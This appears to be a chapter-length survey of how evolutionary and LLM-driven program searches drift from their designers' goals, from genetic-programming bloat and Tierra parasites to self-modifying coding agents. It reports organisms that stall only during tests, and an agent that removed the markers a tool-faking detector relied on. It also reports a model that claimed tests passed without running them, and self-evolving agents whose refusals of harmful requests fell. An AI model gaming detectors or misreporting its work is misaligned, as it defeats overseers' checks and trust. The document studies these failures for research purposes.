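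Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at every whole number. The function cos(2πx) equals 1 at all of these points, so it passes, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Checking the halfway points too would expose this function, but cos(4πx) would pass the new test and still be negative between the checked points. A finer grid therefore rules out only some exploits.

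An evaluator can use a limit on the function's slope to rule out negative values between checkpoints. If the slope is never steeper than L and the checkpoints are a distance h apart, every point is within h/2 of a checkpoint, so the function can fall by at most Lh/2 from its value there. Requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at every checkpoint therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. For cos(2πx), L is 2π and h is 1, so the required value is about 3.1, and the function fails because its value at each checkpoint is 1. The stricter test also rejects some valid functions.

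Mathematicians sometimes choose an inexact score because the exact one gives the search too little guidance. One of the 67 problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. A score that counts only touching pairs does not change when two cylinders move closer without touching. Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on distances worked better and faster. But it also rewards near misses, so a high score does not guarantee that the cylinders touch.

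A participant in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* faced the same choice in a problem about cutting all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. Partial credit for cutting most of the edges would have guided the search, but the participant warned that a 99% solution could look very different from a complete one. An AlphaEvolve developer suggested giving partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missing edge. This lets the search use incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones highest.

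### Results that passed a separate check

Some results of LLM-driven search have passed checks that did not depend on the original evaluator. The strongest example is Georgiev and colleagues' work on Kakeya sets. The setting is a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite side. A Kakeya set is a set of grid points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

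AlphaEvolve's evaluator tested each construction on many large primes, but tests alone cannot show that a construction works for infinitely many primes. So another AI system, Deep Think, derived proofs and formulas for the sizes of the sets, and the mathematicians compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For a three-dimensional construction, a third system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

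One of the new three-dimensional constructions has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points when p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 13, that is at most 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. This is only slightly better than the best earlier result, which has the same two largest terms. But the claim no longer depends on whether AlphaEvolve's evaluator had a loophole.

The evidence for better computer systems is weaker. In their own tests in a simulator, Cheng and colleagues found that their corrected expert balancer matched the balance of an unpublished industrial version and ran 13 times faster, taking 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5. Their transaction scheduling results have some outside support. Their evolved programs averaged up to about 4,200 points. In an audit that appears to use the same scale, Oved and colleagues found schedules that placed every transaction and scored about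 4,400, so a score of 4,200 does not require an exploit.

Poudel and colleagues tested their final cache policy on a second language model and on longer texts, neither of which they had used to evolve it. It beat every comparable method they tested in all 12 settings that discarded at least 75% of the cache. Its success did not carry over to a different kind of task, LongBench-v2, which tests the understanding of long documents. There it scored 0.187, against 0.264 for an existing method. Evolution also contributed little to the policy's success, since the researchers' own redesign had already raised the score to about 91.2 and the final search added only about 0.2.

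The best-supported results involve objects that someone can check completely without trusting the program that produced them, such as a set of points, a packing or a construction with a proof. Mathematical tasks can still have exploits, and participants in the AlphaEvolve study, who worked only on mathematics, encountered them often. Systems tasks can be reliable too. For example, a transaction scheduler is much easier to trust once the evaluator counts the transactions, although the simulator's timings may still be wrong.

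Complete checks can also take a lot of work. The proofs about Kakeya sets in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check them by hand. In four dimensions, they also had no exact formula for the size of the sets to compare with the computed numbers.

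## Selection pressures the designer did not write

The exploits described so far spread because they scored well. But a score only determines how many offspring a program gets. Whether those offspring still work depends partly on how the program is built, and of two programs with the same score, the one whose offspring break less often leaves more descendants. Reproduction therefore selects for traits that the fitness function never mentions, and it can move a population away from the intended objective while the fitness function stays fixed. (In the Price equation, the damage done in copying appears in the transmission term.)

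### Why evolved programs grow

The best-studied case is bloat in genetic programming, where programs often keep growing long after their scores have stopped improving. Much of the added code never runs or has no effect on the output, like a branch multiplied by zero.

Crossover doesn't lengthen programs on average, because when two programs swap branches, one child gains exactly as many elements as the other loses. Poli and colleagues show more generally that under symmetric crossover, which treats both parents alike, the expected average length of the children equals that of the selected parents. If programs grow, selection must be favoring longer-than-average parents, even though the score doesn't depend on length.

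In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli tested whether selection makes programs grow longer, using programs that steer a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection on the score and found that selection caused the growth. Researchers disagree about why selection favours longer programs.

One explanation is that inactive code protects useful code from crossover. Take the program x·x + x, which has five elements, and suppose that crossover replaces the branch at a randomly chosen element. Assume that any replacement changes what the program computes. Now add the term 0·S, where S is a branch of any size. Changes inside S have no effect, because the result is multiplied by zero. If 90% of children come from crossover and 10% are plain copies, the chances are:

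| Program | Elements | Elements in S | Crossover leaves the function intact | Child still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·x + x | 5 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| x·x + x + 0·S | 20 | 12 | 60% | 64% |
| x·x + x + 0·S | 40 | 32 | 80% | 82% |
| x·x + x + 0·S | 80 | 72 | 90% | 91% |

All four programs have the same score, but the 20-element version has more than six times as many working children as the shortest one. The benefit of extra length shrinks as programs grow but never quite disappears.

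The padding 0·S is harmless because it always equals zero. But the search scores programs only at x = 0, 1 and 2, where x(x − 1)(x − 2)·S also equals zero and so protects the score just as well. A 40-element program with this padding has 24 elements in S, and crossover leaves its score intact 60% of the time. At x = 3 the program returns 12 + 6·S instead of 12, and S can change in every generation without affecting the score. Selection would favour this wrong program over the plain, correct x·x + x, although both have zero error at the scored points.

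Langdon and Poli's own explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones at any given score. If programs are built from the four basic arithmetic operations, x and the constant 1, there are 256 programs of five elements, and six of them compute x² + x. Of the 5,120 programs of seven elements, at least 86 do, because multiplying or dividing any part of a shorter solution by 1 gives a longer one. Once a search has stopped finding better programs, most of the children that survive are variants of programs it already has, and most of the available variants are longer.

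Poli and colleagues also describe crossover bias, in which crossover preserves the average program length but spreads the lengths out, producing many very short programs. If one five-element program trades its whole tree for a single x from another, the children have one element and nine. The average is still five, but no one-element program can compute x² + x, so selection discards the short child and the survivor has nine elements. In this account, programs grow because selection removes short ones that are too simple to score well, not because it favours length itself.

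Experiments support parts of these explanations but do not single out one of them. In 1998 Langdon ran the ant problem with mutation alone and still observed bloat, so crossover bias can't be the only cause. He also found that, with a mutation designed to leave length unchanged, a population bloated but searches that follow a single program at a time did not. Langdon concluded that programs bloat both because there are more long programs than short ones for a search to sample and because competition within a population favours programs that reproduce accurately.

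Sean Luke's *Code Growth Is Not Caused by Introns* (2000) is evidence against the protection account. Introns are inactive pieces of code, named after the non-coding stretches within genes. When Luke prevented one kind of inactive code from spreading, the programs grew more. He argued that inactive code is a result of growth rather than its cause. Protection could still contribute to growth in some searches without being necessary for it.

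### Slower programs that survive mutation better

Selection can favour programs that are robust to mutation, even when this makes them worse at what they are otherwise selected for. The clearest evidence comes from digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer and compete for space.

Suppose organism A makes 1.5 copies in the time that organism B makes one. A has 80 essential instructions, and B has 40. A copy works only if none of its essential instructions has mutated. If each instruction mutates with probability u, A makes 1.5(1 − u)⁸⁰ working copies in the time that B makes (1 − u)⁴⁰.

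| Mutation rate per instruction | Working copies of A | Working copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Below about 1%, the faster organism wins. Above it, the slower one does, because more of its copies work.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke et al., 2001) showed that a high mutation rate can favor organisms that replicate more slowly. The researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with a mutation rate four times as high as the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. The researchers then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and in every pair the slower organism won once the rate was high enough.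 "Flattest" refers to the shape of peaks on a graph of replication rate against genetic make-up. The slower organisms occupied lower but flatter peaks, so a mutation slowed their replication less.

In a search for useful software, the equivalent would be a worse program that tolerates edits replacing the best one in the population. Designers usually save the best program found so far, so they don't lose it altogether. An archive should also weaken the pressure for robustness, because a stored program doesn't have to survive copying. Neither safeguard helps if every program must reproduce to persist.

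### Tierra

Some systems have no written fitness function, and their programs compete for processor time and memory. One of the best known is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Lehman and colleagues compare such systems to natural selection, and the usual kind of search to horse breeding, in which people decide which animals to mate.

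Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and placed it in a block of memory. The system gave each program turns on the processor and introduced random errors. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though it deleted programs that caused errors sooner. The system did not measure how good a program was.

Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying. They could still reproduce because a jump in Tierra went to the nearest matching pattern of instructions, rather than to a numbered address, and the system searched neighbouring programs for that pattern too. When a short program called its missing copying routine, the system found and ran a neighbour's. Ray called these programs parasites. They had little more than half as many instructions to copy as complete programs, so they reproduced faster,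 but only while enough complete programs were nearby.

The spread of the parasites changed which traits selection favoured in the other programs. Some of the longer programs became resistant to the parasites. Later, other programs appeared that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Selection changed even though nobody had altered the rules, because each program's environment includes the other programs and changes whenever the population does.

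Selection in Tierra also shortened programs that didn't depend on others, the reverse of bloat. Ray's original program needed 839 processor steps to copy itself, while an evolved program of 22 instructions needed only 146. Each extra instruction in Tierra takes time to copy, whereas in standard genetic programming the software copies long and short programs alike, so padding doesn't reduce a program's number of offspring. Reproduction therefore doesn't favour any particular length in general, and a designer has to check how length affects it in each system.

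### The organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Wilke's co-authors, found a more troubling effect while studying how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. His organisms could perform tasks that made them run faster and therefore replicate faster. To study robustness to mutation separately from this benefit, he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication.

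Lehman and colleagues describe a system that paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. This should have stopped replication rates from rising. They leveled out for a while but then began to climb again.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate at all and passed the test. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

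He then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now used the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test and staying in the population.

This strategy could succeed because the system tested organisms only when they mutated, so an organism that passed once could leave unmutated descendants that never faced the test. If the task gave those descendants a 10% advantage per generation over their competitors, they would make up for the loss of half the original mutants in a little over seven generations.

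Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that tried to replicate faster than its ancestors had. This worked because the system now measured replication during the competition itself, so an organism could no longer behave one way when measured and another way when competing.

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms' behaviour to "playing dead" in front of a predator. The comparison is apt, but nothing in the experiment requires the organisms to have recognised the test or aimed to pass it. Suppose 10,000 mutants replicate faster than their parents, and one of them happens to stall on the numbers used in the test. The test removes the other 9,999, and the survivor's offspring inherit both its fast replication and its stalling. The test selected against fast replication only on those inputs, while the main environment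 continued to favour it.

Very simple programs can exploit a regularity like this. Lehman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. The experimenters always alternated food and poison. The networks that did well had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. They based each choice on the opposite of their most recent reward, which gave the right answer every time until the experimenters randomised the order.

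### Telling direction from luck

Unlike genetic drift, bloat, robustness and Ofria's results have a direction. In the earlier example, the rival to x·x + x had a three in ten chance of taking over. That chance would be higher if its offspring were more likely than other programs' offspring to keep their parent's score. A single run can't show whether such a pressure exists, since the rival can win either way. Repeated runs from the same starting point can, because drift takes them in different directions while a selection pressure pushes most of them the same way.

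Larger populations make it easier to distinguish selection from genetic drift. Chance matters less when more programs reproduce, so a large change that could be drift in a small population is unlikely to be drift in a population of 10,000.

But a consistent direction of change doesn't prove that selection is responsible. The process that makes new programs can produce some kinds more often than others even if every program survives. This matters particularly with language models, which don't edit code at random.

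Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to study this directly. They gave a language model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for one changed version, accepted any valid answer, and repeated this 300 times in each chain. They counted the different programs each chain visited, and also the different program structures, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. For comparison, they ran chains with classical random mutation.

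In 87% of the 150 language-model chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps. Classical mutation produced about 143. The wording of the request made a large difference, as 30 repeated chains for each of four prompts showed:

| Instruction to the model | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
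| "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical mutation, for comparison | about 270 | about 143 |

Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. This comparison of models had only one chain per prompt.

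This comes from the model's own tendencies. It cannot be selection, because every valid program survived, or genetic drift in the usual sense, because there was no population from which chance could eliminate anything. The counts appear to include the starting program, since a chain of 300 changes could not otherwise contain 301 programs. An average of 1.7 structures therefore means that most chains under that prompt never left the structure they began with. This bias could slow goal drift when the starting program is sound, but it could also keep a search close to a bad starting program.

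The experiment used one small language, and Gurkan and colleagues compared only the form of the programs, not their behaviour. They left open how the bias interacts with selection.

### What researchers have measured in LLM-driven search

Program length is the trait with the most evidence, and it doesn't always increase. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four search systems and five language models. On mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.7 times as many numerical constants. On competitive programming tasks, which started from large programs, neither the length nor the number of constants changed much.

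Growth of a third is modest and may not be bloat, because the scores were also improving and the extra code may have helped. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a case closer to classical bloat in *LLM-Meta-SR*. They used a language model to evolve rules for choosing parents in another evolutionary search. Without measures to limit length, the average code length grew over the generations, and they link this growth to stagnating performance. They ran each version of their system only three times.

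van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, also found that code grew, particularly when GPT-4o wrote it. They measured length in tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as names and operators. More complex programs tended to score better at general optimisation and at packing items into bins. For the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, complexity increased during the search although simpler programs tended to do better.

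This growth was most consistent in LLaMEA, which by default keeps one parent and generates one child at a time, replacing the parent only when a child improves on it. Equally good programs therefore never compete to reproduce accurately, so protection from damaging edits probably doesn't explain the growth. The model may simply tend to add code, or the additions may have raised the score.

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for the model's influence. On the same ten systems tasks, programs written by GPT-5 averaged 461 lines and those by Gemini 3 averaged 289. The search system mattered about as much: programs averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve and 458 with ShinkaEvolve. These figures measure average length, not growth. Cheng and colleagues also found that length in itself did not determine how well a program worked, although in a network-congestion task, GPT-5's longer programs contained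 memory errors that Gemini's shorter ones did not.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found repetition in searches with selection. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines that the same lineage had previously deleted. This share increased over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs, and deleted lines typically returned after five iterations. The pattern resembles the cycles that Gurkan and colleagues found without selection, so the model's tendencies probably account for some of it. Restoring a line can also be reasonable, for example after an edit that lowered the score.

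None of these studies measured whether programs evolve to withstand a language model's edits. There are two reasons to expect this pressure to be weaker than in classical genetic programming. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, the best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting program, which leaves few generations for small advantages to accumulate. Language models also break programs less often than random crossover does, so padding helps less. If padding raises the share of working offspring from 10% to 64%, it multiplies their number by more than six, but if it raises the share from 90% to 95%, their number grows by less than 6%.

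Researchers could test this question fairly easily by taking early and late programs from the same lineage, asking the model for a hundred edits of each without selecting among them, and comparing how often the edited programs keep their parent's score. If edits of the late programs preserved the score more often in most repeated runs, and chains without selection showed no such change, selection for robustness would be the likely cause.

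## Programs that modify their own code

In most of the searches described so far, random mutation or a language model produced the offspring, and the evolved programs could not change how that process worked. When a program also writes its successors, a flaw in the fitness function can favour the wrong programs and also change the successors they write.

If one child in 1,000 normally contains an exploit, twenty children have a 2% chance of including one. If selection has favoured a lineage whose own editing code puts an exploit into one child in 20, that chance rises to 64%, and most of the children inherit the same editing code. The designer can fix the evaluator and delete every child with an exploit, but the parent may survive because it earned its score without one, and it will keep producing exploits at the higher rate. The variation term in the Price equation then depends on a trait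 that selection can act on.

### Eurisko and autoconstructive evolution

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the early 1980s, is a classic example of a program that could modify its own methods. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces it to Lenat's earlier Automated Mathematician, which used heuristics (rules of thumb) to propose and evaluate mathematical concepts. Eurisko stored its heuristics as objects that it could modify and test, so it could also search for better search methods.

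According to an often-repeated anecdote, one of Eurisko's heuristics earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Suppose each discovery adds 10 points to the rating of every heuristic credited with it. A heuristic that makes three discoveries gains 30 points, while one that makes none but adds its name to fifty gains 500. If the system then uses highly rated heuristics to write new ones, a heuristic that has discovered nothing determines what the search tries next.

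Ren and colleagues repeat the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed heuristics that had drifted in unproductive directions. Schmidhuber worked on rival methods and is a co-author of the survey, so he is not a neutral judge. If he was right, the user was part of the evaluator, and Eurisko's own ratings alone would not have kept the search productive.

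Lee Spector applied a similar idea to genetic programming and called it autoconstructive evolution. Each program contains the code that builds its children, so the methods of variation evolve along with the programs.

Selection for offspring that still work can halt the search. For example, one program might copy itself exactly, while another with the same score makes changes that break six in ten of its children and improve one in ten. The copier has two and a half times as many working children, so it can take over the population before the rare improvements spread, and the search then finds nothing new. The designer can forbid exact copies, but a program can satisfy that rule by changing only an inactive piece of code, which leaves its children computing the same thing.

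### What a proof would not settle

Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change raises its expected utility, a number that represents how well it achieves its stated goal. *Goedel Machines* presents a theorem that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits on what any formal system can prove.

The theorem concerns the stated utility, which may differ from what the designer wants. Suppose the utility is the score from the original version of Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking simulator, in which a force that gets too large rolls over to zero. If the machine's axioms describe this bug accurately, the machine can prove that a violent controller scores better than a gentle one. The proof would be correct, but the new controller would wreck the aircraft. If the axioms leave out the bug, the machine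 can be wrong even about the score.

Requiring a proof can also prevent a mistaken utility from being corrected. Suppose the utility is the negative of the total error at x = 0, 1 and 2, and the machine already has zero error there. A designer notices that the utility ignores other inputs and proposes that the machine minimise the error at every whole number from 0 to 100 instead. The new version cannot score higher than the old one under the current utility, so no sound proof can show that it does, and the machine rejects the change.

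Nobody has been able to use the Gödel machine to improve practical software, because it requires a proof that each change to its code will be beneficial, and such proofs are infeasible. For example, even an extra testing tool may not help a coding agent, because the benefit depends on how the agent's language model responds to the tool.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system evolves coding agents, programs that give a language model tools for reading, changing and running code. The model stays frozen, and evolution changes the Python code around it, including the prompts, tools and workflow. A run starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files.

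In each iteration, the algorithm first chooses a parent from the archive. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen, which rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. For example, if the weight were the score divided by one plus the number of working children, an agent with a score of 50 and four working children would have a weight of 10, while an agent with a score of 20 and none would have a weight of 20.

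A language model then analyses the logs from the parent's benchmark tests and proposes a feature that might help. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary coding problem and edits a copy of its own code to solve it. The edited copy is a new agent.

Testing proceeds in stages because a full test is expensive. On SWE-bench, the set of real Python problems described earlier, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is then tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of an agent's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200.

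Finally, the system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It discards the rest. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, which Zhang and colleagues kept fixed to save computing time.

### How much the agents improved

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on the SWE-bench sample had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

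Most of the improvement was real, but the gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark, as expected when a search picks its winner by the score on a small sample. An agent that solves 30.7% of all tasks has a standard error of 6.5 points on a sample of 50, so it could score 38% with ordinary luck.

Many of the changes were sensible engineering. Agents gained an editing tool that could replace a passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and a workflow that made several attempts and had a language model choose the best one. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved agent solved 33.0% and the starting agent 23.0%.

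Results on a benchmark that a run did not use are better evidence against overfitting. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so later modifications did not benefit from improvements in the agents, and scores rose early and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. It made very little progress on SWE-bench, because a bad change made later changes harder. In the full system, by contrast, the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that had scored below their parents.

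The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because modifying an agent is a coding task, and the version with a fixed editor gives the argument some support. But an agent can become better at editing without becoming more likely to make the edits the designer wants. Greater skill also makes it easier to make changes that raise the score without improving the agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something that matters, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse over generations.

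### The agent with a perfect score

An appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a run with this kind of failure. The aim was to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from faking its use of tools. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

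Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log with no faked tool use and up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. To detect faking, they had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

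Over 150 iterations, one agent reached an average of 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had tried real remedies, such as removing faked tool calls from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had changed the log format and removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to alter them, so the model could still fake tool use without being detected.

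Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that such exploits were more common when they did not. Hiding it was not enough here because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could edit that code. A comment described the change as a move to a structured format, which made it look like routine tidying. It is unclear from the edit alone whether the model meant to defeat the detector.

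This exploit could also misdirect later self-modification. The system uses an agent's logs to decide what to change next. Once the logs no longer show faked tool use, nothing in them would prompt the system to fix that problem in the agent's descendants. Meanwhile, the perfect score makes the agent more likely to become a parent.

### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's own score imperfectly predicts how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which researchers at the Saudi university KAUST presented in 2025, therefore rates each agent by the combined performance of its clade, the branch of the family tree that grows from it. Ordinary evolution already favours programs whose offspring work, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects for this explicitly.

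Here are three invented agents with their descendants' scores:

| Agent | Own score | Descendants' scores | Descendants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 41, 44, 47 | 44 |
| B | 35 | 52, 55, 61 | 56 |
| C | 30 | 28, 100, 100 | 76 |

A is the best parent by its own score, but the descendants show that B is better, which is the kind of case the method is meant for. But if C's two perfect-scoring descendants exploit the evaluator, the same method ranks C first. C earned its own score without exploits, so inspecting how it solved its tasks would reveal nothing wrong. Judging agents by their descendants can therefore favour agents that contain no exploits but tend to produce descendants that do.

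*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every agent's clade could do what a Gödel machine does. Knowing these values would not correct a wrong utility, because a clade's value is still a total of scores. In practice, the system also has to estimate that value from the descendants it has seen.

### Editing the improvement procedure

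The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its agents' ability to carry out a change, but the procedure that decides what to change stays fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. They point out that the original design makes sense only if the task resembles self-modification. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code.

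A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves the problem, and the meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent itself, so the improvement procedure can also evolve. The meta agent can look at earlier agents and their results, and it receives the number of iterations left in the run.

| System | What the agents can rewrite | What makes an agent a likely parent | What stays fixed |
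|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their prompts, tools and workflow | A high score and few children | The procedure for proposing changes, the choice of parents, the archive, the benchmark and the model |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Their own code | Successful descendants | The benchmark that scores the descendants |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | All their code, including the procedure for proposing changes | A high score and few children | The choice of parents, the evaluation and the model |

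Hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although their design was not specific to coding. They also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and these gains carried over to held-out tests. Some evolved ways to store what they had learned and track their performance.

In another experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is direct evidence that a search can improve how programs make their successors, and that the improvement can carry over to a new task. An improvement procedure that evolved under a faulty score could presumably carry over its flaws in the same way, even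 if the new task's score was sound.

The wider range of tasks also makes the fitness function harder to get right. In the paper-review task, the agent predicts whether a paper was accepted, so an agent that reproduces reviewers' prejudices can score well. In the robotics task, the agent writes the reward function used to train a robot, so a mistake in how the agent is scored can lead it to write a flawed one.

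Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating self-improvement, and they kept the tasks, models and evaluation fixed. A fixed evaluator stops an agent from rewriting the tests, but the missing markers showed that the agent's own records can still be unreliable.

### Changes to workflow, tools, memory and weights

Researchers also use "self-evolving" for agents that learn from experience without searching through a population of programs. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured whether several kinds of self-evolving agents became less safe. Only one of its tests involved a search that selected programs by score.

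| What changed | Selection among scored programs? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow code | Yes | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Memory of coding strategies | No | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Memory of dealings with users | No | Actions against the interests of users or others rose from none to 71.8% on average |
| Tools that the agent had made | No | 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average, with no earlier figure for comparison |
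| Model weights | No | Every model trained on data it had generated itself became less safe |

The workflow test used AFlow, a system that searches through a tree of possible programs instead of breeding a population. AFlow started with a workflow that generated one answer with a language model, and improved its score on ordinary programming problems over 20 iterations. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them in a final step. This helped with programming, but for harmful requests, the final step tended to select a detailed harmful program over a harmless imitation. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

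The extra attempts alone could greatly reduce refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three refuse only 4.8% of the time. A workflow that returns a program whenever any attempt produces one would then refuse at that rate, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Real attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. The refusal rate fell even though the language model had not changed and the search had never scored a harmful request, so this is goal drift in a property that the fitness function did not measure. Adding a safety instruction to the final step reduced the success rate of harmful requests only to 77.5%.

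Selection did not cause the memory results. In the first memory test, a coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench and then received the summaries along with harmful requests. In the second, the researchers wrote most of the memories, so the 71.8% figure measures how models respond to misleading memories and is little evidence of how often agents acquire them.

Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each test used only ten questions, so the results show when the behaviour changed more clearly than how much it changed. Models that trained themselves declined more gradually.

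The tool tests covered eight models and used 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a model could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it in the other, where a security flaw would matter. The share of unsafe results ranged from 56% to 76%. These results show that models often write or use tools carelessly, but they don't show that repeated modification makes models more careless.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying agents with copies that could not modify themselves. The agents were personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, and financial and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first worked on five tasks and could update its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The feedback covered only whether it had completed the task, not whether it had done so safely. Das and colleagues then turned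 off the updates and gave the agent five safety tests.

Across three language models, the agents that had modified themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unmodified copies failed none. The unmodified copies had no failures because Das and colleagues kept tests that the unmodified agent passed, then revised them in search of cases that only the modified agent failed. Across all the candidate tests, the modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unmodified ones 833 (24%). Even this gap of eight percentage points may be too large, because many of the candidates came from the same search for failures.

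Self-modification also raised the share of tasks the agents completed during the safety tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. Changes to tools led to the highest rate of safety failures, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked. Das and colleagues did not breed competing versions of these tools, so their results concern what one agent writes and keeps. A search that scored only completed tasks would not have scored a version any higher for protecting private details by default.

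## Whether an evolved program can pursue an aim of its own

An agent that edits its own code makes plans and chooses tools, so people naturally describe its failures as the pursuit of a wrong goal. For an evolved program, that description could mean three different things:

- A faulty score. A test that checks only whether a list is in order gives full marks to an empty list, whatever the input was.
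- A narrow rule. The score is right about every case it covers, but the program works only on cases like those. The rival to x² + x, which is right at 0, 1 and 2 and wrong at 3, is an example.
- An aim of its own. The program compares possible outcomes by some criterion and acts to bring about the best one, and its criterion differs from the designer's.

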